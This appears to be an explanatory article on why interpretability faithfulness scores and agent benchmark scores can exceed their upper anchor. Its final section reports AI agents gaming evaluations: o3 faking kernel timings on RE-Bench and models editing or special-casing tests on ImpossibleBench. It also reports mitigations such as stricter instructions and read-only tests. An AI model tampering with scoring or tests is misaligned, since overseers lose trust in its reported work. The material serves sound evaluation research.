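| Pythia-70m | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

Hanna and Mueller used the same faithfulness formula as the MIB benchmark and averaged the score over the sentences. Their baseline, or lower anchor, is the model with all features set to zero. A score of 3.48 means that, on average, the circuit moved the logit difference 3.48 times as far from the baseline as the full model did. For example, if the logit difference were −1 at the baseline and 1 in the full model, a circuit that scored 3.48 would have a logit difference of 5.96.

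The paper describes the circuit's logit difference as "over 300% higher than the full model's", which is imprecise. A ratio of 3.48 means 248% higher, and it compares shifts from the baseline, not logit differences. The score is also an average of ratios, so a few sentences where the full model's logit difference was close to the baseline may have inflated it.

Hanna and Mueller think the likely cause is that the circuit lacks many important features that favour the garden-path reading. This is plausible. Leaving out features that favour the comma moves the circuit towards "was", but that produces an overshoot only if the full model also lies on the "was" side of the baseline. Since Pythia-70m prefers the comma on these sentences, the baseline would have to prefer it even more strongly. The raw logit differences would show whether it does.

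When Hanna and Mueller lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, getting close only with many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and thousands in Gemma-2-2b. This fits their explanation, since many features with small effects could together provide the missing opposition. It is weak evidence, though, because a circuit that includes everything is the full model, so its score must end at 1 whatever caused the overshoot. Lowering the threshold also adds features of both signs at once, so a better test would be to add only the ones that favour the garden-path reading.

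The score's uneven path as the circuit grows is less surprising. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a circuit's match with the full model on a single input is a poor guide to how similar their computations are. A small circuit may match the model's output on that input by chance, then match it less closely as it grows, even while it becomes more like the full model across all inputs. In the two-component example, a circuit with only the first component scores 1.67, and adding the second lowers the score to 1. If a third component added 1 and a fourth subtracted 1, including them in turn would raise the score to 1.33 and then return it to 1.

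### Probability and logit difference

Hanna and Mueller selected features by their effect on the difference in probability between the two continuations, but measured faithfulness with logits. This may be part of the reason features were missing, because a component can change logits a lot while hardly changing probabilities.

In the two-component example, suppose the model can choose only between the right answer and one wrong answer. The logit differences then convert to these probabilities:

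| Components kept | Logit difference | Score from logits | Probability of right answer | Score from probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| First only | 5 | 1.67 | 99.3% | 1.09 |
| Second only | −2 | −0.67 | 11.9% | −0.84 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 95.3% | 1 |

When the score is computed from probability, the overshoot shrinks from 67% to 9%. Even a circuit that gave the right answer a probability of 1 would score only 1.10. A researcher could easily dismiss such a small excess as noise and miss the negative component behind it.

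Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability starts. A probability near 100% barely rises when a negative component is removed, and a probability near 0% barely falls when one is restored, even if the logit changes a lot.

That is probably why Zhang and Nanda detected only one of GPT-2 small's negative heads when they swapped a name in the prompts and used probability as the metric. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, they detected both heads using probability. With logit difference, they detected both heads under either kind of corruption. The noise may leave the probability spread more evenly across the names, so that the probability of "Mary" has further to fall.

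Logit difference ignores every token except the two that the researcher compares. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. A component that raises both names' logits equally would change that average but not the logit difference.

### Overshoots with a known source

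Two recent studies looked inside models to find out why a part outperformed the whole. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b, a model for programming, was almost 100% accurate, while the full model averaged 96%. To score the head, they converted its output directly into logits and checked whether the right token scored higher than three alternatives, each with a different number of closing parentheses.

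Rai and colleagues found that most components were reliable only for a particular number of parentheses and often favoured wrong tokens as well as right ones. In their account, errors occur when these unreliable components outweigh the few reliable ones. They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable components by up to 2. Accuracy rose from 0% to around 100% in some models, and general coding ability did not decline.

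This is good evidence that the models already contained components that could solve the task, but weaker evidence about what limited the full models. Amplifying a good signal can overcome many kinds of interference, so the improvement doesn't show which components were interfering. These components also differ from GPT-2's negative heads, which systematically oppose copied words.

Gao and Gao went further in identifying which parts of a model work against others. Their prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. About 90 heads in Qwen3-4B find earlier sentences of the same kind and copy their labels. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against the label that appeared most recently.

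They chose the brakes using one set of prompts and ablated them together on another. The model's margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, nearly tripled, rising by 1.39. Ablating 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by only 0.22. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increases were 1.90 and 0.12.

Components that lower the full model's score would be easy to miss if tested one at a time. Gao and Gao tested 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B. No single head changed the margin by more than 0.12, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. A high inclusion threshold would exclude heads with such small effects, as may have happened in the garden-path study.

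Ablating the brakes makes the model more confident in the right label on average, but also more dependent on the order of the examples, which the average margin doesn't reflect. The copying heads favour recent examples, and without the brakes the model leans towards whichever label came last.

Gao and Gao found an overshoot in a circuit too. They kept 189 heads and the late MLPs active at the position where the model answers, and replaced the outputs of all other heads there with values from similar prompts. The circuit did better than the intact model:

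| Margin | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| No heads kept | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Intact model | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 189-head circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Normalized score of the circuit | 2.29 | 2.33 |

The 24 known brakes can't explain this because the circuit includes them. To find the source, Gao and Gao took the intact model and removed the heads the circuit omits from one group of layers at a time. Removing those in layers 20–27 raised the margin by 0.40 for symbols and 0.99 for rare words. In layers 28–35, the gains were 0.35 and 0.65. Removing those in the early layers slightly lowered the margin. On balance, the omitted late heads therefore act as additional brakes.

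These separate changes add up to 0.68 for symbols and 1.47 for rare words, but the circuit outscored the intact model by 0.89 and 1.26. The mismatch suggests that the groups interact, so their separate effects can't fully account for the overshoot.

Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads there doesn't reduce performance. That is reasonable if a circuit only has to contain everything that supports the answer. If it has to reproduce the model's behaviour, a score of 2.3 means it lacks important components.

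### Proof of a missing negative component

To prove that a missing component causes an overshoot, researchers have to identify the component and show that restoring it removes the overshoot. In the two-component example, adding the second component back must lower the score from 1.67 to 1. In a real model, researchers should choose candidate components using one set of prompts and restore them on another, so that chance effects in the first set don't count as evidence.

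Researchers should also restore only the candidates and compare the result with restoring the same number of random components from the same layers. Restoring the candidates should lower the score by about as much as their measured contributions predict. Removing them from the full model should raise its score, although self-repair may make the rise smaller than expected.

For the 189-head circuit, this would mean identifying the late heads responsible and adding only those back. If adding them returned the margin to the intact model's value, but adding randomly chosen late heads left it well above that value, the identified heads would explain the overshoot.

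## When does the intervention itself produce the strange score?

A circuit can outscore the full model because it is missing a component. The ablation itself can also raise the score, because the replacement values can affect the answer.

### Zeros, averages and other prompts

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into such a test, including which parts to overwrite, with what, and at which positions in the text. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

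A circuit for recalling sports illustrates the effect of the replacement value. The language model Pythia-2.8B reads "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and must then complete "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of". The right answer is always football, basketball or baseball, and the score is the share of prompts on which the right sport gets the highest logit of the three.

Miller and colleagues first ablated the whole model to measure the score without any of the circuit intact. When they replaced the model's values with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used values from another prompt instead (resample ablation), accuracy was 0%. The other prompt always named a player of a different sport, such as Babe Ruth, so the model received a strong signal for a wrong answer.

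The model's 0% accuracy on a three-way choice is far below chance because it was answering the other prompt, not avoiding the right answer. The proposed circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, but did much better under mean ablation. The low score doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who wanted to find where the model looks up a player's sport, not every component needed to name it.

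| Replacement | What it can add |
|---|---|
| Zeros | A state that the model may never enter in normal use |
| Average over prompts | A blend that no single prompt produces |
| Values from another prompt | A signal for the other prompt's answer |

### The 150% circuit

The circuit for the "John and Mary" task consists of attention heads and particular connections between them. But in the test that gave 87%, Wang's team ablated only the heads outside the circuit, so the heads inside it could still send outputs to each other over connections that the circuit doesn't include.

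When Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit instead, faithfulness rose to about 150%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name about 1.5 times as strongly as the full model did. The median was also well over 100%, so the few prompts with extreme ratios can't be the cause. On balance, the ablated connections had therefore been lowering the score.

Using values from other prompts instead of averages also lowered the score, although for connections the difference was within the noise. Ablating at every position in the text, instead of only those that the circuit leaves out, lowered it too.

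Miller and colleagues think the connection-level test with specific positions most closely matches what Wang's team proposed. If they are right, the 87% score came from a less accurate test, which tested a larger circuit than the proposed one and gave a more reassuring result.

They found similar problems with a circuit that completes documentation for Python functions in a small four-layer model. Its discoverers had also specified connections and positions but tested only whole heads at all positions. When connections were ablated, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. Scores dropped sharply when the circuit was limited to the specified positions, which suggests that it relies on computation at positions its discoverers had left out.

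### How the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues go further and argue that no circuit is correct for a set of prompts until the researcher also chooses an ablation. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a network's weights, so the right explanation is known in advance. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

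One connection in this network carries only the position of each character. The program needs this information, but it is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys it, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation substitutes values from another input, which preserves the information, so the connection is unnecessary under this method.

This had already caused a misleading result. Conmy and colleagues tested three automated methods for finding circuits on this network and a similar one. They used the zero-ablation circuit as the answer key, but the methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered the key. When Miller and colleagues switched to the resample-ablation key and applied all three methods to connections, each method recovered the circuits perfectly.

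The same choice arises in the "John and Mary" task. Researchers should use zeros if they want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and averages if they only want to know how the model picks between names.

The argument is convincing for information that stays constant across prompts, but it doesn't justify every disagreement between tests. The gap between 87% and 150% arose because the test didn't match the proposed circuit. Miller and colleagues themselves say that researchers should test a circuit made of connections by ablating connections.

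### Dormant pathways

Researchers can also patch only part of a component's activation. An activation is a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a model may store a piece of information along one direction in that space. To patch a direction, researchers move the activation along it until it is level with the activation from another prompt:

patched activation = a + (p′ − p)v

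Here a is the original activation, v is a direction of length one, and p and p′ are the positions of the original and the other activation along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units. Units h1 and h3 both equal the input, and h2 is always 0. The output is 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3, so only h3 does any work. Unit h1 is disconnected because nothing reads it. Unit h2 is dormant, which means that it could affect the output but never varies. Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in values from a run with input 5:

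| Direction patched | h1, h2, h3 after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 in equal parts | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works in three steps:

1. The two runs differ along the combined direction, but only because h1 differs.
2. To remove that difference, the patch has to move along the combined direction, which raises h1 and h2 by 2 each.
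3. The change in h1 has no effect. The change in h2 adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output, which becomes 5.

The network stores its input in unit h3. The output is exactly what it would be if the researcher had found that unit, but h3 is still 1.

### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction in GPT-2 small that encodes which of the two names came first. They patched between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with the first two names swapped. The right answer to both is "Mary", but a model patched with the name order from the other prompt should answer "John".

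The score is the percentage by which the patch reduces the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". At 0% the difference is unchanged, at 100% the two logits are equal, and above 100% "John" has the higher logit. A complete reversal, with "John" as far ahead as "Mary" was before the patch, would score 200%.

They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched, on the residual stream after layer 8 and on the MLP in layer 8. The information about name order has to pass through the residual stream at that point, but Wang's team had found that the MLP plays no significant part in the task.

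| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP appears to carry almost half of the signal, but patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right answer. If a researcher set the effect of the whole MLP to 1, the direction would score about −5.8. The direction's effect mostly disappears without the disconnected part, which does nothing by itself. As in the three-unit network, the patch picks up a difference along one direction and writes it into another.

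In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part has little effect. Further tests also supported the view that the model uses this direction. The genuine mechanism therefore produced the score of 140.7%, while the misleading one produced a score that looks ordinary, 46.7%.

An MLP has many disconnected directions. The one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions can't affect the output. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) expect dormant pathways wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random layer can't have learned to track the order of names, so this result is their best evidence that the effect comes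 from the method.

They found the same pattern when the model recalled facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, they trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Patching these directions often changed the fact that the model recalled, but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect, as did patching the directions without their disconnected parts.

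### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the results are facts about how information is spread across a network, and that interpretability methods should be able to discover such facts.

Their main technical argument is that the test for an illusion also classifies a faithful direction as an illusion. They take h3 from the three-unit network and remove its disconnected part, which leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5, so h3 appears to be an illusion too.

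However, the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this vector is shorter. After rescaling, the same patch gives an output of 5, and the discrepancy disappears. This contradicts Wu and colleagues, who write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. Even the rescaled test isn't useful in this network, because the output depends on a single direction in the hidden layer, so the misleading combination of h1 and h2 would also pass. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction between faithful and dormant directions is artificial in such a small network, since a different choice of axes would swap their roles.

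Wu and colleagues also object to the score. The misleading direction scored 46.7% but flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They correctly point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50% without changing the model's behaviour. But GPT-2 small is far more confident than in that example. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and reducing that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

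The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one particular answer. The conference version, which Geiger joined as an author, says the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. The "John and Mary" results don't have this problem, because they come from prompts not used in training.

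Much of the remaining disagreement is about what patching is for. A dormant pathway works as well as any other for controlling the model, but the random-weights result is a strong objection to using a patch as evidence of how the model normally computes its answer. The conference version recommends searching in places that all the information has to pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

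### Estimates from gradients

The effects of separate interventions need not add up to the effect of making them together, because neural networks are nonlinear. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the contributions of 50 sparse-autoencoder features into two perpendicular parts and measures how much the model's prediction loss rises when each part is removed. In Pythia-70M, removing one part has 105.3% of the effect of removing both, even though removing the other part also raises the loss slightly. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one part has 106.7% of the effect of removing both, but removing the other lowers the loss, and the two effects nearly add up to the whole.

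Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching that treats the network as if it were linear. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component or connection. Attribution patching estimates every effect at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. It multiplies each gradient, the rate at which the output starts to change as an activation changes, by the full size of the patch.

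Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared these estimates with true patching on the Python documentation task. The agreement was weak, with one set of scores accounting for only 27% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

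The slope alone doesn't show that, because an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and a correlation that weak would give a slope of about 0.52 even if both sets of scores were equally spread out. Better evidence comes from the connections with the most extreme estimates. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one such connection from its clean to its corrupted value. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight line based on the initial rate overshot the result. The other extreme cases had similar curves.

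The method still found circuits despite these errors. On two of three tasks, it recovered the known connections better than the slower method it was meant to approximate. An estimate can separate important connections from unimportant ones even if it measures their importance poorly.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second term to the estimate:

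effect ≈ gradient × patch + ½ × curvature × patch²

The curvature measures how fast the gradient itself changes along the patch. Suppose that a fraction t of a patch changes the output by (1 − e^(−3t)) / 3, which rises quickly and then levels off. The gradient at the start is 1 and the curvature is −3:

| Method | Estimated effect | Estimate / true effect |
|---|---|---|
| True patching | 0.32 | 1 |
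| Gradient only | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Gradient and curvature, one step | −0.50 | −1.58 |
| Gradient and curvature, five steps | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The gradient alone greatly overshoots, and the curvature correction makes the score negative because the curve bends too much for a single step. Splitting the patch into five steps and remeasuring the gradient and curvature at each one nearly removes the error.

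Zhang and Wang observed the same behaviour in real models. Their error measure covers the five components with the largest true effects and divides the average error by the range of true effects. They used the "John and Mary" task and a test of factual recall:

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
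| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On names, the five-step correction removes most of the error in two models, but a one-step correction more than doubles the error in Pythia-410M. On facts, neither version helps much, so a corrected estimate can still be far from the true effect.

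Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the patched component, which was between 2 and 66 times smaller than the curvature of the whole network and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting neurons with this local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

The second term also helps identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate, and a ratio near 1 means that the estimate may be wrong by as much as its own value. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

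Attribution patching can also underestimate effects. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect in the "John and Mary" task, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. This underestimate doesn't produce a strange score, so a researcher who checks only extreme values would overlook the head.

### Worse circuits with better scores

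Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness test can give the worse of two circuits the higher score. They call the underlying problem context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces those signals. One circuit may tolerate the replacements better than another without being a better account of the model.

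They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including "John and Mary", and ten in small models with known mechanisms. In each comparison, the two circuits had the same size. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model on 100 prompts. To decide which circuit was really better, Geng and colleagues counted how often each gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, always under resample ablation. (In one task, they counted correct answers instead.)

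They ran four automated search methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method found. EAP is the attribution-patching method of Syed and colleagues, and EAP-IG is a variant that combines gradients from several points along the patch. ACDC tests connections one at a time with activation patching, and Edge-SP learns by training which connections to keep. The table gives the share of pairs from the pretrained models in which the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score:

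| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss under resample ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 |

A score that ranked circuits at random would be wrong about half the time, so at some of these rates the score is close to useless. But the rates under resample ablation, from 13.2% to 24.4%, probably overstate the problem. The average loss in the last column is how many more prompts the better circuit answered correctly, which is one or two out of 100, so some of these pairs might switch places on a new set of prompts. The two measures can also disagree harmlessly, because KL divergence depends on the whole output distribution and the yardstick depends only on the final answer.

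The higher rates under mean and zero ablation are partly due to how the comparison is set up. The reference always uses resample ablation. If the choice of ablation helps define the task, a circuit that does well under zero ablation may be better at a different task.

Some errors are too large for noise to explain. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones. On a task about comparing years, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit with the better score gave on average 25.5 percentage points fewer correct answers. Even under resample ablation, the loss was at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs in the pretrained models.

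A score inside its nominal range can mislead as much as one outside it, and researchers have less reason to question it. KL divergence, for example, can't show an overshoot, so the worse circuit appears to be the closer match. Using several metrics doesn't reliably prevent this. Among circuits from the search methods, KL divergence, logit difference and probability all favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and 144 of those involved a loss of at least five points.

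To test whether context distortion was the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside them, trying up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

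The check on a second set of prompts makes it unlikely that the reversals were flukes of particular prompts. It also shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but not that the restored context is the right one. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some selections might also reverse a correct ranking. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often that happens. Restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a new faithfulness score.

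## What does it mean when an AI agent scores better than a task should allow?

An AI agent can legitimately score above 1 by doing a task better than the expert who set the upper anchor. An agent that tampers with the scoring program can get the same score. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone, although tampering is much easier to notice on some scales.

### Legitimate overshoot on RE-Bench

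RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One task is to make a training script run faster, and another is to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. Each task comes with a working but mediocre starting solution, which scores 0. An expert's reference solution scores 1.

The reference solution is good but not the best possible, so people sometimes beat it. When METR gave the tasks to 61 experts in 2024, 24% of their eight-hour attempts matched or exceeded the reference. One AI agent also wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did.

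On the speed tasks, RE-Bench uses the logarithm of the running time as the raw score. This changes how an extreme result looks. Suppose again that a program takes 100 seconds at the start and an expert cuts that to 40:

| Running time | Score from seconds | Score from the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 64 seconds | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 40 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 16 seconds | 1.40 | 2 |
| 0.01 seconds | 1.67 | 10.05 |

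A time of 16 seconds could be a real achievement, since it improves on the expert's time by the same factor as the expert improved on the original. A time of 0.01 seconds almost certainly isn't real. On a linear scale, the two results have similar scores of 1.40 and 1.67, but on the logarithmic scale the second score is five times the first.

The upper anchor isn't a hard limit in newer benchmarks either. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, sets it at an estimate of what current technology can attain. Some of these estimates come from a model or a reference solution and others are targets that the task authors chose, so agents may exceed some and never reach others. METR (2026) included a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun in its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The original is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.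 Each new record is faster than any earlier time, so an evaluator can't treat a time as suspicious just because nobody has reached it before.

### High scores that led to cheating

In June 2025, METR showed that unusually high scores could help researchers find AI models cheating on a large scale. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes how METR picked out the RE-Bench runs in which OpenAI's o3 model scored anomalously well and read what the model had done. In one run, o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its program instead returned an answer that the scoring program had already computed and disrupted the timing, so it appeared to take almost no time.

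The researchers used the high scores to identify three groups of tasks. They then read every o3 run in those groups, including the ones with ordinary scores, and found far more cheating than the high scores had revealed, because many attempts to cheat had failed. An agent that tries to cheat and fails may score no better than an honest agent, or worse. High scores are therefore a good way to find tasks with a loophole, but they don't reliably show how often a model looks for one. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

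METR found cheating in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its larger suite of software tasks, compared with about 30% on RE-Bench. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted it to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software that connects the model to its tools differed between the two suites.

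The search methods differed too. People read every run in the three RE-Bench groups, but on HCAST a second AI model read the transcripts first and people checked only what it flagged. Some of the gap could therefore come from undetected cheating on HCAST, but probably not most of it, since the second model would have had to miss nearly all the cheating there.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the behaviour well. After o3 proposed one of its cheating plans, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. They also tested whether added instructions would reduce cheating on the task of speeding up a training script, running each version 20 times. Without an extra instruction, o3 described a plan to cheat in its first response in 80% of runs. The rate was also 80% with "Please do not cheat", 95% with a request to use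 only methods the designer probably intended, and 70% with each of two other instructions. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. They also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which they used on rare occasions.

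### When the scale hides the cheating

Looking for impossibly high scores won't catch cheating on HCAST, because no score can exceed 1. Many of its tasks are pass/fail, so an agent that solves the task and one that rewrites the test both get exactly 1.

Researchers can also create this problem afterwards. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* dataset takes results from METR's published logs in which each RE-Bench run counts only as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds in 97% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 62%. This makes the models easy to compare, but a run that just reaches the threshold and a run with an impossible time both appear as 1. *OWE-Bench* caps its leaderboard scores at 100%, which has the same effect. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of a training run, also caps its main score at 1. However, it has a separate measure that can exceed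 100%, so readers can still see when an agent has passed the anchor.

With capped scores, evaluators have to examine how the agent got its result. METR compared the two approaches on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where both were possible:

| | Flagged by the AI monitor | Missed by the AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the high-score check | 2 | 1 |
| Missed by the high-score check | 2 | Unknown |

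The high-score check found three of the five known cases and the monitor found four, with two cases found by both. Ecologists use the overlap between two samples to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same calculation gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases in total, which suggests that both methods missed one. But five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the calculation assumes that the methods miss cases independently, which may not be true. Both methods would probably miss a cheat that gains only a few points and that the agent never mentions. METR concludes that its counts may be significant underestimates.

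Both methods also raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to select runs for people to read. A high score often comes from good work. Even a careful reader can't settle every case. One RE-Bench task allows only a small set of operations, and many agents got very high scores by using forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its list because the agents may have forgotten the rule. In another task, agents often tried to read answers that they wrongly believed were stored on the machine, and METR counted these attempts as cheating.

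### Tests that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids much of this ambiguity by using tasks on which an honest agent should score zero. The tasks come from two established coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems) and SWE-bench (real faults in open-source software), with the tests changed to contradict the written task description.

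Each benchmark has two versions. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 5 when the function should return 4. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different result for the same input. The agent has instructions to follow the description and not to edit the tests. An agent that passes has therefore broken an instruction, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

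GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks on one-off SWE-bench, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4. On one-off LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. To cheat on conflicting SWE-bench, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests unchanged and wrote code that recognized them or interfered with the comparison of results.

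An honest agent should score zero only if the altered tests are impossible to pass. An AI model wrote the alterations, so Zhong and colleagues ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the original fix and on an empty one, and removed any task that either passed. This excluded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

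The check is incomplete because a different correct fix might pass where the original fails. In one of the paper's examples, the conflicting test requires an error message to match two names, the missing attribute and the property that refers to it. A message that mentions both names would pass both tests and arguably satisfy the description too. The maximum score without cheating is therefore probably a little above zero. A few such tasks couldn't account for a rate of 76%, but they matter for a model that passes only 1% or 2%.

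Several changes to the setup reduced cheating:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
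| Option to report a faulty task and stop | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| No repeated submissions | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The loosest instructions on LiveCodeBench were to follow the description and pass all tests. An agent can't do both, so a model that made the tests pass arguably obeyed half of the request. The next version dropped the demand to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time.

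The strictest version told the agent to look for tests that contradict the description, and to stop and explain if it found any. That brought GPT-5 down to 1% and o3 to 33%. METR's plain "Please do not cheat" had almost no effect, perhaps because it gave o3 no other way to finish. The strict instructions and the option to stop both give the agent another way. But they also describe the exact fault that Zhong and colleagues planted, so they may help much less on a task that is merely very hard, where the tests are right and the agent has nothing to report.

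Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on that benchmark. This restriction worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and less well against models that cheated in other ways.

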